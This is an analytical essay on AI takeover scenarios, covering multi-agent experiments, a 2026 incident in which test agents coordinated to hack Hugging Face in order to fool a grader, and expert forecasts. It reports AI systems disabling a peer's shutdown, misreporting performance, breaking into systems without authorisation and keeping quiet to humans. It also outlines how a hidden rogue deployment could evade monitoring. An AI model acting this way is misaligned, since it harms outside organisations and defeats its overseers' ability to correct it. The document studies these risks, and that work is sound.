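The results also depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found something closer to the reverse in slightly older models, where Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Experiments in which copies of one model follow each other's example are therefore weak evidence of what AIs from different developers, with different goals, would do when they met.

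### Alliances and contests between different models

Some smaller experiments put different models together. In early 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, set several models to operate competing vending machines in a simulation, with instructions to make as much money as possible. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to fix prices. It also steered them towards expensive suppliers and charged a large markup to a competitor that had run out of stock. This is evidence for both alliance and rivalry. As bargaining theory would predict, the agents cooperated against their customers, where all of them gained, and exploited each other elsewhere. But they had been told to compete, and a price agreement in a simulated shop is far easier to keep than an agreement to divide the world.

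In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a Berkeley-led team (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models would protect one another from shutdown. The team gave models tasks that, if done honestly, would lead to another model's shutdown, and told them how they had interacted with that model in the past. Some models protected their peer without being asked to, for instance by misreporting its performance or interfering with the shutdown. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown almost always for a cooperative peer and 15 percent of the time for an uncooperative one.

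Of these experiments, this one most strongly supports Karnofsky's worry that AIs might side with one another against people. It bears on the second step, because an AI with helpers inside its opponents' systems would be much harder to remove. However, protecting the other model didn't require the helper to give up anything it had been told to value. Potter and colleagues didn't test whether rival AIs would protect a competitor that might later defeat them. The models might also have been acting out familiar stories in which loyal robots save each other.

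In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. The models deceived each other and tried to predict each other's moves. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give in or withdraw, even when losing badly. This apparent rivalry counts against the tidy settlements in *AI 2027* and Veld's story. But their roles made them rivals, and a model that plays a stubborn president in a game with no real casualties may bargain differently when acting for itself.

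Contests in which AIs attack and defend real software are closer to the fifth step. *Cybersecurity AI: Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (Balassone et al., 2025) tested AI agents in 23 hacking competitions where each side had to break into the other's systems while repairing its own. Defenders patched a flaw 54 percent of the time, and attackers got in 28 percent of the time. The defenders' rate fell to 24 percent if only patches that kept the service running were counted, and to 15 percent if the defenders also had to prevent every intrusion. By those stricter standards, neither side had a clear advantage.

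That is roughly what we would expect from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example of the 100 flaws, since a defender has to do more than an attacker to succeed. The agents in these contests were similar in ability and much weaker than the models of late 2026. Setting GPT-6.2 Astra against a defender several months behind it would better test whether a small lead is decisive. Zero Energy had no such defender, although the institute plans to add active defences to its ranges.

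## What AI agents did in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company without being told to, unlike the models in those experiments, which researchers had instructed to break into computers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills when about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents’ behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI’s *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, 26 August, also covers the weeks before and after the attack.

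### The attack on Hugging Face

From 7 July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, the agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access, and ran the test without many of the safeguards in its public products. About 95 percent of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

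Some of the 898 tasks were impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Stuck agents looked for other ways to pass. On the evening of 8 July, one of them set up a message board that others could read, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

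Most agents never found the board. The 1,200 that did would be only 6 percent of the total even if OpenAI had launched just 20,000. Most of these had looked for a way to cheat, and many had used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning.

Early on 11 July, an agent extracted data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others dropped their own projects to join in. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the board took part. By the next morning they had spread through much of Hugging Face's infrastructure and were sharing private records with one another.

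### Why they did it

The agents no longer needed the answers to their tasks, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce them. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated grader to fail anyone who had not used the intended flaw. They hoped to learn from Hugging Face how the grader worked so that they could fool it.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as seeking logins or shared infrastructure more generally. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications closely. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

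OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents were trying to get around. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, so the attack gained them nothing.

This behaviour fits Omohundro's and Bostrom's prediction that AIs with ordinary goals will acquire resources. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and many sought access that might be useful for almost any goal. But the score remained their goal. The agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the attack didn't help with the test.

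### How the agents worked together

That coordinator had the same task as the agent that started the board, and that agent gave it its notes. The coordinator had a large computing budget and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face and assigned participants to different parts of it.

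The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could claim a job, ask others to wait or veto a plan. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped answering, so another agent announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. But the rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead because nobody had replied. Another complained that a peer was ignoring requests to pause and blocking its work.

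Some experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little computing time left, and sometimes pressured them heavily. One volunteer tried to delay for two hours, but apparently went ahead after a recruiter told it that the result would save hundreds of others. Another agreed to end its run early despite having a very large budget left. An earlier volunteer never reported back, and the others warned everyone not to repeat its experiment.

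The agents probably sacrificed less than it seems. Many volunteers believed that the grader would fail them anyway, and one reasoned that its prospects were perhaps already close to zero. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its attempt to protect its score. But agents also shared discoveries when they had nothing to gain. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which models learned to work in teams.

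Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A few refused to take part. One agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it because it would mean manipulating a real person. More often, agents with doubts went along with the group. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

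Hundreds of agents joined a forbidden project within hours, and none of them told a human. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered telling one. This gives some support to Karnofsky's worry that AIs might unite against people. However, the agents had little to gain by exposing the project, and some saw no way to reach anyone.

### How it ended

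At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs, but don't know why. Because of these stoppages, and because the attack had revealed little about the grader, activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. One of them mistook the lockout for a technical fault and waited for the service to recover.

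Between 13 and 19 July, agents also broke into OpenAI's network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI discovered them after a security alert on 19 July and began stopping the tests. The next day it connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack, and it announced this on 21 July. The company calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it did not affect customer data or products.

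Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several chances to act sooner. Agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this late that month. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents brought down an internal service. The repairs happened to erase a message board that agents had built, but the leaders handling the outage didn't know the board existed, and new agents soon built another.

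OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' reasoning but did not use it during these tests. The company estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In later tests, the instructions and software that surround its public models reduced their tendency to attack infrastructure, sometimes by a hundredfold or more. The incident is therefore better evidence of what poorly supervised agents will do than of how OpenAI's products behave.

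### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with unusually good access, including to the models' unedited reasoning. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents to search it, and the agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. They also could not run the internal model themselves, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests.

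The investigation's independence is open to dispute. OpenAI paid no fee, but it supplied free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. It also set the dates the investigation covered, could remove any non-public information, and limited the number of direct quotations from the models' reasoning. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except in the cases they mark.

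The result is hard to see as a whitewash, since it describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents knowingly attacking another company. A bigger problem is the investigation's narrow scope, which left out the break-in at OpenAI itself, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Those questions matter more to the takeover scenario than the exact number of messages.

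### How Hugging Face responded

A language model that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts helped to detect the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but the work was blocked by their safeguards, which could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own computers instead.

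Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. The intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had altered the models and datasets it hosts for the public. It repaired the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), the company had also published an in-depth report by the end of the month, while OpenAI had offered only seven bullet points.

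The defence succeeded, but the attack was not a severe test of it. Many of the attackers had stopped before the lockout, for reasons that seem unrelated to Hugging Face. An AI determined to keep its access would have prepared for attempts to remove it.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude entered the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. The software developer Willison (2026) thought the incidents were similar to OpenAI's but less impressive.

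Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. They were looking for a hidden piece of data, as the exercise required, and took real systems for part of it. The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised this in all four of its runs, but carried on. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data.
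- Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. It published a harmful program that ran on 15 real systems, and then entered one company's infrastructure.
- An unreleased test model stopped by itself once it concluded that the system it had broken into was real.

The newest of the three behaved best, but three cases without experimental controls are too few to establish a trend. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By then, the UK AI Security Institute had reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately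 gave it internet access. According to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer.

Anthropic also investigated where such behaviour might come from by training a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. The same model before that training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. OpenAI similarly found that a training run that contributed to its internal model rewarded complex cheating, and that such cheating became more common during the run.

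These findings partly answer Thorstad's objection about training. Training can evidently produce models that will harm outsiders to get a better score. That behavior is still very different from wanting to disempower humanity, and neither company found evidence of such a goal.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

People directed the attacks that followed in the autumn, using AI agents as tools. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers combine software intended for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This makes their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploit. It thinks good security practice would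 prevent nearly everything it has seen.

The people behind these attacks may do very little themselves. The security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attackers chose the target and gave only rudimentary instructions, and the agent found a way in within 90 minutes. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the European Commission was among the victims of such tools, and that the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use them. The attacks are currently easy to detect because they generate so much activity, but the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

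The size of the increase is less clear. As late as 3 November, experts had not seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Four weeks later, some security companies were turning away clients because they could not keep up, though others thought the problem was less serious (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*).

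Attacks that overstretch defenders would help an AI trying to seize computers, but they also push owners to repair weaknesses they have ignored for years. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, compares the coming period to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the undergrowth. The NCSC thinks AI will probably help attackers more than defenders at first, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

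### Which of the six steps the incidents reached

1. The agents partly achieved the first step, getting compute that nobody had given them. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and had full administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. But they used these machines to look for information and reach other systems, while OpenAI's own computers continued to run the models.
2. They did not show that they could keep machines against attempts at removal. They had access for days mainly because nobody had stopped them, and they lost it at Hugging Face once the company acted. The message board did return after OpenAI erased it, which suggests that removing one group of agents is not enough if the next group has the same habits.
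3. They turned greater numbers into greater capability, but not by seizing compute. Wijk and colleagues think that together they achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. OpenAI had launched all of these agents itself, however, and they did not build a better model.
4. They did not control any infrastructure that the public depends on. The agents overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services and had administrator access to part of its research network. The human-directed attacks in the autumn caused some outages, but that is disruption, not control.
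5. They did not defeat any rival AIs, and nobody observed AIs competing for control. The agents got in one another's way, and a few took destructive action to stop others transferring private data, but these were disputes within a largely cooperative group.
6. They gained no lasting advantage. The attack on Hugging Face was over within days, and OpenAI began shutting down the remaining tests as soon as it discovered the break-in on its own network.

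The agents' cooperation is weak evidence about how rival AIs would behave, because these agents had almost nothing to compete for. A way to fool the grader would have helped all of them, and one agent's passing score did not hurt the others. Nearly all of them were also copies of the same model. AIs that each wanted permanent control of the world could not share success so easily. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack was the closest the incident came to AIs on opposing sides, but people decided what the defending AI did.

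## Forecasts and expert judgement

The July attack did little lasting damage, but it changed what several well-informed people expect to happen next. Some of them have seen unreleased models or unpublished records, so their opinions deserve attention. But they are guessing about an event that has never happened, and many have careers or investments that depend on the answer.

### Amodei's forecast

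Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). In it, he worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". That period runs from March to September 2027, so nobody can check the forecast yet.

Headlines usually omitted the forecast's conditions. Amodei is describing a swarm more capable than the July agents and similarly misaligned, and he assumes that AI keeps improving at an accelerating rate. He says such a swarm could take over the internet, not that one will. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and expects the scale to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without better safeguards.

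He reasons from the recent acceleration of AI and the behaviour of the July agents. He infers that the agents did little harm because they lacked the ability to do more. This inference is reasonable, since many of them noted that the attack was wrong and carried on.

Getting from there to the whole internet is much harder. The AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks agents can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, agents could complete tasks 2.4 times as long after six months and 5.9 times as long after twelve. Whether this would be enough depends on how far short the July agents fell, which Amodei doesn't estimate.

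In October, Anthropic's Zhou and Freeman argued that small models might spread across cheap household devices. Reactions varied widely, according to *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the study and saw no security crisis in a small model running on cheap televisions. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more troubled by the idea of a worm that could improvise. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the likelihood was unknown, but neither zero nor a certainty. Martin is right about the present, but Zhou and Freeman's claim was mostly a forecast about small models at the end of 2026, which can be checked several months before Amodei's.

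*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, opens by recalling the three-step plan from September. It neither repeats nor withdraws that month's botnet forecast, so the forecast appears to stand. Most of the sequel is about legislation and Anthropic's voluntary measures, as the list of topics in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) shows. Stanton (2026) also summarises the sequel in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

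The sequel makes the claim harder to test. Amodei argues that the probability of disaster from AI isn't fixed, and that the right choices could make the risks very small. Anthropic has also begun to slow itself down. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. If AI companies slow down and no botnet appears by September 2027, Amodei could fairly say that his conditions weren't met. Even without a slowdown, the absence of a botnet would not refute him, because a swarm might be able to take over the internet but never try.

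### What security experts made of it

Three days after the first essay, Sabin published several security executives' reactions. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify objected that the internet consists of many different networks and technologies, which makes a single takeover nearly impossible and very expensive. Dhamani also asked what "take over" would mean in practice.

The objection is strong against the word "entire". Slammer could infect nearly every machine within its reach because they all had the same flaw, but an AI would need many different ways in. The variety of flaws offers less protection the more easily an AI can discover new ones by itself, and GPT-6.2 Astra did original research to break into the Zero Energy test network. An AI could also cause a catastrophe while controlling only a tenth of the world's connected devices.

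Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, emphasised cost. Hijacked devices cost the operator of an ordinary botnet very little, but an AI swarm needs models and compute. Lee called this need "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The seller of a commercial model can watch for suspicious activity and cut off access, while an open model requires hardware that somebody has to pay for.

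That control works only if someone is monitoring the AI. The July agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, yet OpenAI took days to discover what they were doing. An AI could also steal compute instead of paying for it. But the devices that are easiest to hijack can run only small models, so Lee's argument still applies to a swarm of the most capable models.

Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that anyone can invent such plots without showing how one event leads to the next. That is a fair criticism of Amodei's essay, which covers the botnet in a single sentence. Sabin adds that Amodei seems to have extrapolated from the July agents, whose safeguards were switched off.

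Other executives thought very large damage was feasible. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars of damage by compromising only a few widely used software suppliers. Jack Nelson of Ivanti thought that thousands of agents making merely adequate decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption. The CrowdStrike outage makes such disruption plausible.

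These two groups disagree less than they seem to, because both of their claims could be true. Dhamani and Notch doubt that a swarm could take over the internet, while Madduluri and Nelson argue that it could do enormous damage.

On 23 September, the Associated Press reported that John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thought a takeover of the internet by an AI model was unlikely anytime soon. He said he would take the idea more seriously if there were theoretical evidence that such a model could replicate itself on other systems, but that the most capable models need huge data centres, which few places have. Hürriyet Daily News also ran the article, as *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*.

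Palisade's experiments and the study by Zhou and Freeman partly meet his first condition, but they used small models, so they don't answer his point about hardware. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of new technologies, suggested that an AI might get around the hardware problem by renting computers from a cloud company or running on machines whose owners didn't know it was there. Its developer could not then switch it off, though the cloud company still could once it noticed.

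### Whether the July attack was halfway to a takeover

Cotra was one of the three outside investigators of the July attack. In late August she judged that it was "more than 50% of the way" to a complete takeover, which would begin with the AI company itself, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

Cotra was comparing the attack with typical misbehaviour from six months earlier, not giving a 50 percent probability. At that earlier time, a single agent might edit a test so that its faulty code passed. The July agents were far more numerous, worked together, pursued a more ambitious goal for longer and went to greater lengths to deceive the grader. She thought another jump of that size could lead agents to try very hard to keep a secret operation running inside the company that built them.

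On 30 August Cotra explained that the six months applied only to the first stage of a takeover. Some readers had thought she was predicting a complete takeover in that time, and one had replied that most of the obvious means, such as a sudden coup by robots, would not be available by then. In the first stage, agents establish a hidden rogue deployment on the company's computers. They then recruit each new model as the company builds it, and weaken the systems that might detect them. The company hands over more and more of its work to AI, until the rogue AIs control both the company and the development of future models. By that time governments and armies may depend on those models too, so the rogue AIs could seize power by force.

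Cotra gave more detail in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. The first group might consist of 100 to 10,000 agents, few enough to escape notice. She doesn't know whether agents could already do this, because it depends on security arrangements she can't fully see. She thinks they quite likely will be able to by about the end of February 2027, unless companies improve their security dramatically.

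Cotra found it reassuring that the July agents hardly thought about humans. Those that gained administrator access at OpenAI were so conspicuous that the security team soon found them. But she suspects that this happened only because of how the test was set up. If the agents had read that people, rather than an automated grader, would examine their work, they might have put the same effort into deceiving people. That is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test, because the company has shut down the main model involved.

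The 50 percent figure is much less informative than the comparison behind it. A percentage needs a known end point, and nobody knows how much more ambition, cooperation or deceptiveness a takeover would require. The figure also measures the agents' inclinations and omits most of the abilities they would need. Of the six steps, the July agents completed only parts of the first and third. Cotra's route is shorter because the swarm stays inside a company that supplies its compute.

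Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed her, found the argument persuasive even though he thinks superintelligence may be five to ten years away. He pointed out that public evidence doesn't rule out a lasting rogue deployment at OpenAI after 12 July, or that agents copied their own weights elsewhere, though he doubts that they did. But failing to rule out these events is very weak evidence that they happened. He also cited Hugging Face's technical report, which describes 11 machines on which the intruders' processes would have restarted after being deleted. This suggests that the intruders could resist removal better than the attack's quick end implied.

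Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that AIs coordinate better than people and act much faster. The July agents organised themselves quickly, but their rules for working together often failed. Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, said no company had a robust solution to these problems.

Others blamed OpenAI more than its agents. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told the Associated Press that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do, including communicating with one another, and that the test's security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne called the attack a case of negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue.

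Their explanation fits the evidence well, but it makes later incidents less likely only if companies become more careful. It also fits part of Cotra's argument, since she expects a swarm to gain its first foothold because nobody is watching closely. The main disagreement is over whether better security would prevent a repetition. It should if July was mainly a failure of security, but if training makes models value success over the rules, more capable models may get past better security as well.

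### From a hidden foothold to ruling the world

An AI that secretly ran a few thousand copies of itself would be dangerous but very far from world domination. Ten thousand copies would be less than 1 percent of the millions that Amodei expects computing clusters to run by about 2027. The company could still switch off the machines, replace the model or retrain it.

A rogue deployment would also have to stay hidden for a long time while the company built the models it hoped to recruit. If, for illustration, each month brought a 10 percent chance of discovery, the deployment would have a 28 percent chance of lasting a year and an 8 percent chance of lasting two. At that rate, a slower intelligence explosion would help people a great deal. Cotra accepts that extra time gives people more chances to notice, but doesn't think it would necessarily be enough, because each new model could help the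 deployment hide better. If the monthly chance of discovery fell from 10 percent to 1 percent after the first six months, the deployment would have a 44 percent chance of lasting two years.

Control of the company would give the swarm more compute and the power to shape later models, but other companies and governments would still have their own AIs. Patel argues that copies of one model in similar circumstances think so much alike that if one decided to join a conspiracy, the others probably would too. That helps to explain why the July agents cooperated so readily, but it gives no reason to expect the same from a competitor's AI, which was trained differently. Cotra's outline covers a single company and leaves open whether the swarm would defeat outside AIs, ally with them or be exposed by them. The swarm might never face a strong rival if governments all relied on that company's models,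 but the fifth step would remain if they relied on several companies.

Cotra uses a far higher standard in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, where she defines *self-sufficient AI* as AI that has enough factories, mines and robots to keep expanding its own population without human labour. Such AIs could maintain the power stations and repair themselves even if a plague killed everyone. An AI could rule through human workers before it reached this point. A hidden foothold at one company doesn't require self-sufficiency, so someone can think a foothold is likely within months and still think self-sufficient AI is many years away.

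### Surveys and formal forecasts

Surveys reach people who don't write essays about AI, though the most useful ones date from before the events of 2026. The largest is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024). For this survey, the research project AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. About 15 percent of those invited took part, and people with strong opinions may have been more willing to answer.

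The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 for its study *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023). The participants were 80 experts on various global risks and 89 *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting short-term events. They discussed the questions for months and could revise their answers.

| Respondents | What they estimated | Median |
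|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | The chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5 percent |
| AI researchers, 2023 (a different subgroup) | The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10 percent |
| AI experts, 2022 | The chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3 percent |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38 percent |

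The first two answers can't both be right, because any disaster caused by a failure to control AI is also a disaster caused by AI and so can't be the more likely of the two. AI Impacts asked each question to a different group, but the groups were large and random, so the wording probably accounts for much of the gap. Mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. A single percentage from such a survey is therefore a very rough indication of what researchers believe.

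The tournament's question about extinction was also narrower than the takeover scenario. An AI might take control and leave people alive, as happens in several of the written scenarios, so a forecast of extinction is at best a lower limit for a forecast of takeover. The superforecasters' past success is some reason to listen to them, but it came on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting superintelligence.

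In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why the two sides disagreed. The participants spent weeks studying and debating each other's arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that at the end, the typical concerned participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.12 percent. This suggests that unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments was not the main reason for the disagreement.

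None of these questions was about one AI defeating its rivals. The closest is in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), which covered 75 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations. They had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and judge which kind was most likely. In one option, a single hostile AI quickly became capable of dominating the world. Others included a takeover by many AIs, a gradual loss of human influence, a war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse.

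Although the respondents had chosen to work on AI risk, on average they considered victory by a single AI only about as likely as each of the other options, and they had little confidence in their answers. Someone who put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent and attributed one fifth of that to a single AI winning would put the chance of that outcome at 2 percent.

### Who benefits from which answer

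Amodei's warning could help his company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), published while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Dave Karpf argues that the proposed rules would all benefit Anthropic and would require its competitors to copy what it already does. He thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but secondary to commercial ambition. *Hugging Face*, from the business newsletter Stratechery, dismisses the proposal as unrealistic and aimed mostly at political control of AI. Anthropic is now publicly listed, and Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8 percent on news of the sequel.

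But delaying a model for six weeks sets a company back in a close race, so the warnings aren't simply advertising. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* even argues that Anthropic understated the risks in an earlier report on recursive self-improvement.

The critics have interests too. The security executives whom Sabin quotes work for companies that sell protection or training, and fear of attacks can increase their sales. But some of them were sceptical, so this motive does not predict their views very well. Guerrero-Saade, who blamed OpenAI's negligence, sits on a risk council that advises the company. According to Platformer, investors have complained that talk of a slowdown is an attempt by the leading companies to get favourable regulation, or a threat to openly available models. A slowdown could also reduce the value of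 those investors' holdings. The Platformer columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

Independent evaluators have some such ties too. METR, where Cotra works, exists to assess dangerous AI and needs AI companies to give it access. Karpf fears that evaluators who sit beside much better-paid Anthropic employees will eventually apply for jobs there. That pressure would tend to make METR too lenient with the companies, while its mission might make it too quick to see danger. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that the pressure to be lenient hasn't silenced it.

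These interests are good reasons to ask for evidence, but we can't use them to work out who is right. They also don't explain why forecasts from people with no obvious stake differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

### How similar assumptions lead to very different probabilities

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, divided the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. These differ from the six steps of takeover, but the method is similar. He gave the premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, each assuming the earlier ones were true, which multiply to about 5 percent. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

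The phrase "on the assumption that the earlier ones were true" matters a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI has a 0.7 chance of achieving each of the six steps, independently of the others. Its chance of achieving all six is 0.7⁶, or about 0.12.

Now suppose that we don't know how capable the AI will be. There is a 0.3 chance that it is so capable that each step succeeds with probability 0.98. Otherwise, each succeeds with probability 0.58. The average chance per step is still 0.7, because 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.58 = 0.7. But the chance of completing all six is now

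0.3 × 0.98⁶ + 0.7 × 0.58⁶ ≈ 0.29.

This is about two and a half times as high, even though the probability of each individual step is the same. Roughly nine tenths of the total comes from the case in which the AI is extremely capable. An AI that can seize data centres and keep them is probably also good at defeating rivals, so success at one step makes success at the others more likely.

The answer therefore depends mostly on how likely that case is. Lowering its probability from 0.3 to 0.05 reduces the chance of all six steps to about 0.08, while raising it to 0.6 increases the chance to about 0.55. Two people could agree on how hard each step would be for each kind of AI and still give probabilities of a takeover that differ sevenfold.

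The same example helps to explain why people drew such different lessons from July. If the steps are independent, success at the first doesn't change the probability of success at the second. In the second version, one success raises the probability that the AI is the extremely capable kind from 0.3 to 0.42, and a second raises it to 0.55. Someone who thinks this way will be much more alarmed by an early success than someone who treats the six steps as independent.

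One failure at any step would lower that probability from 0.3 to 0.02. But the lower probability applies only to the AI that failed, and its successor may be far more capable. All these numbers are invented, and so is the assumption that there are only two kinds of AI. In reality, the difficulty of each step would also depend on how well people and rival AIs had prepared for it.
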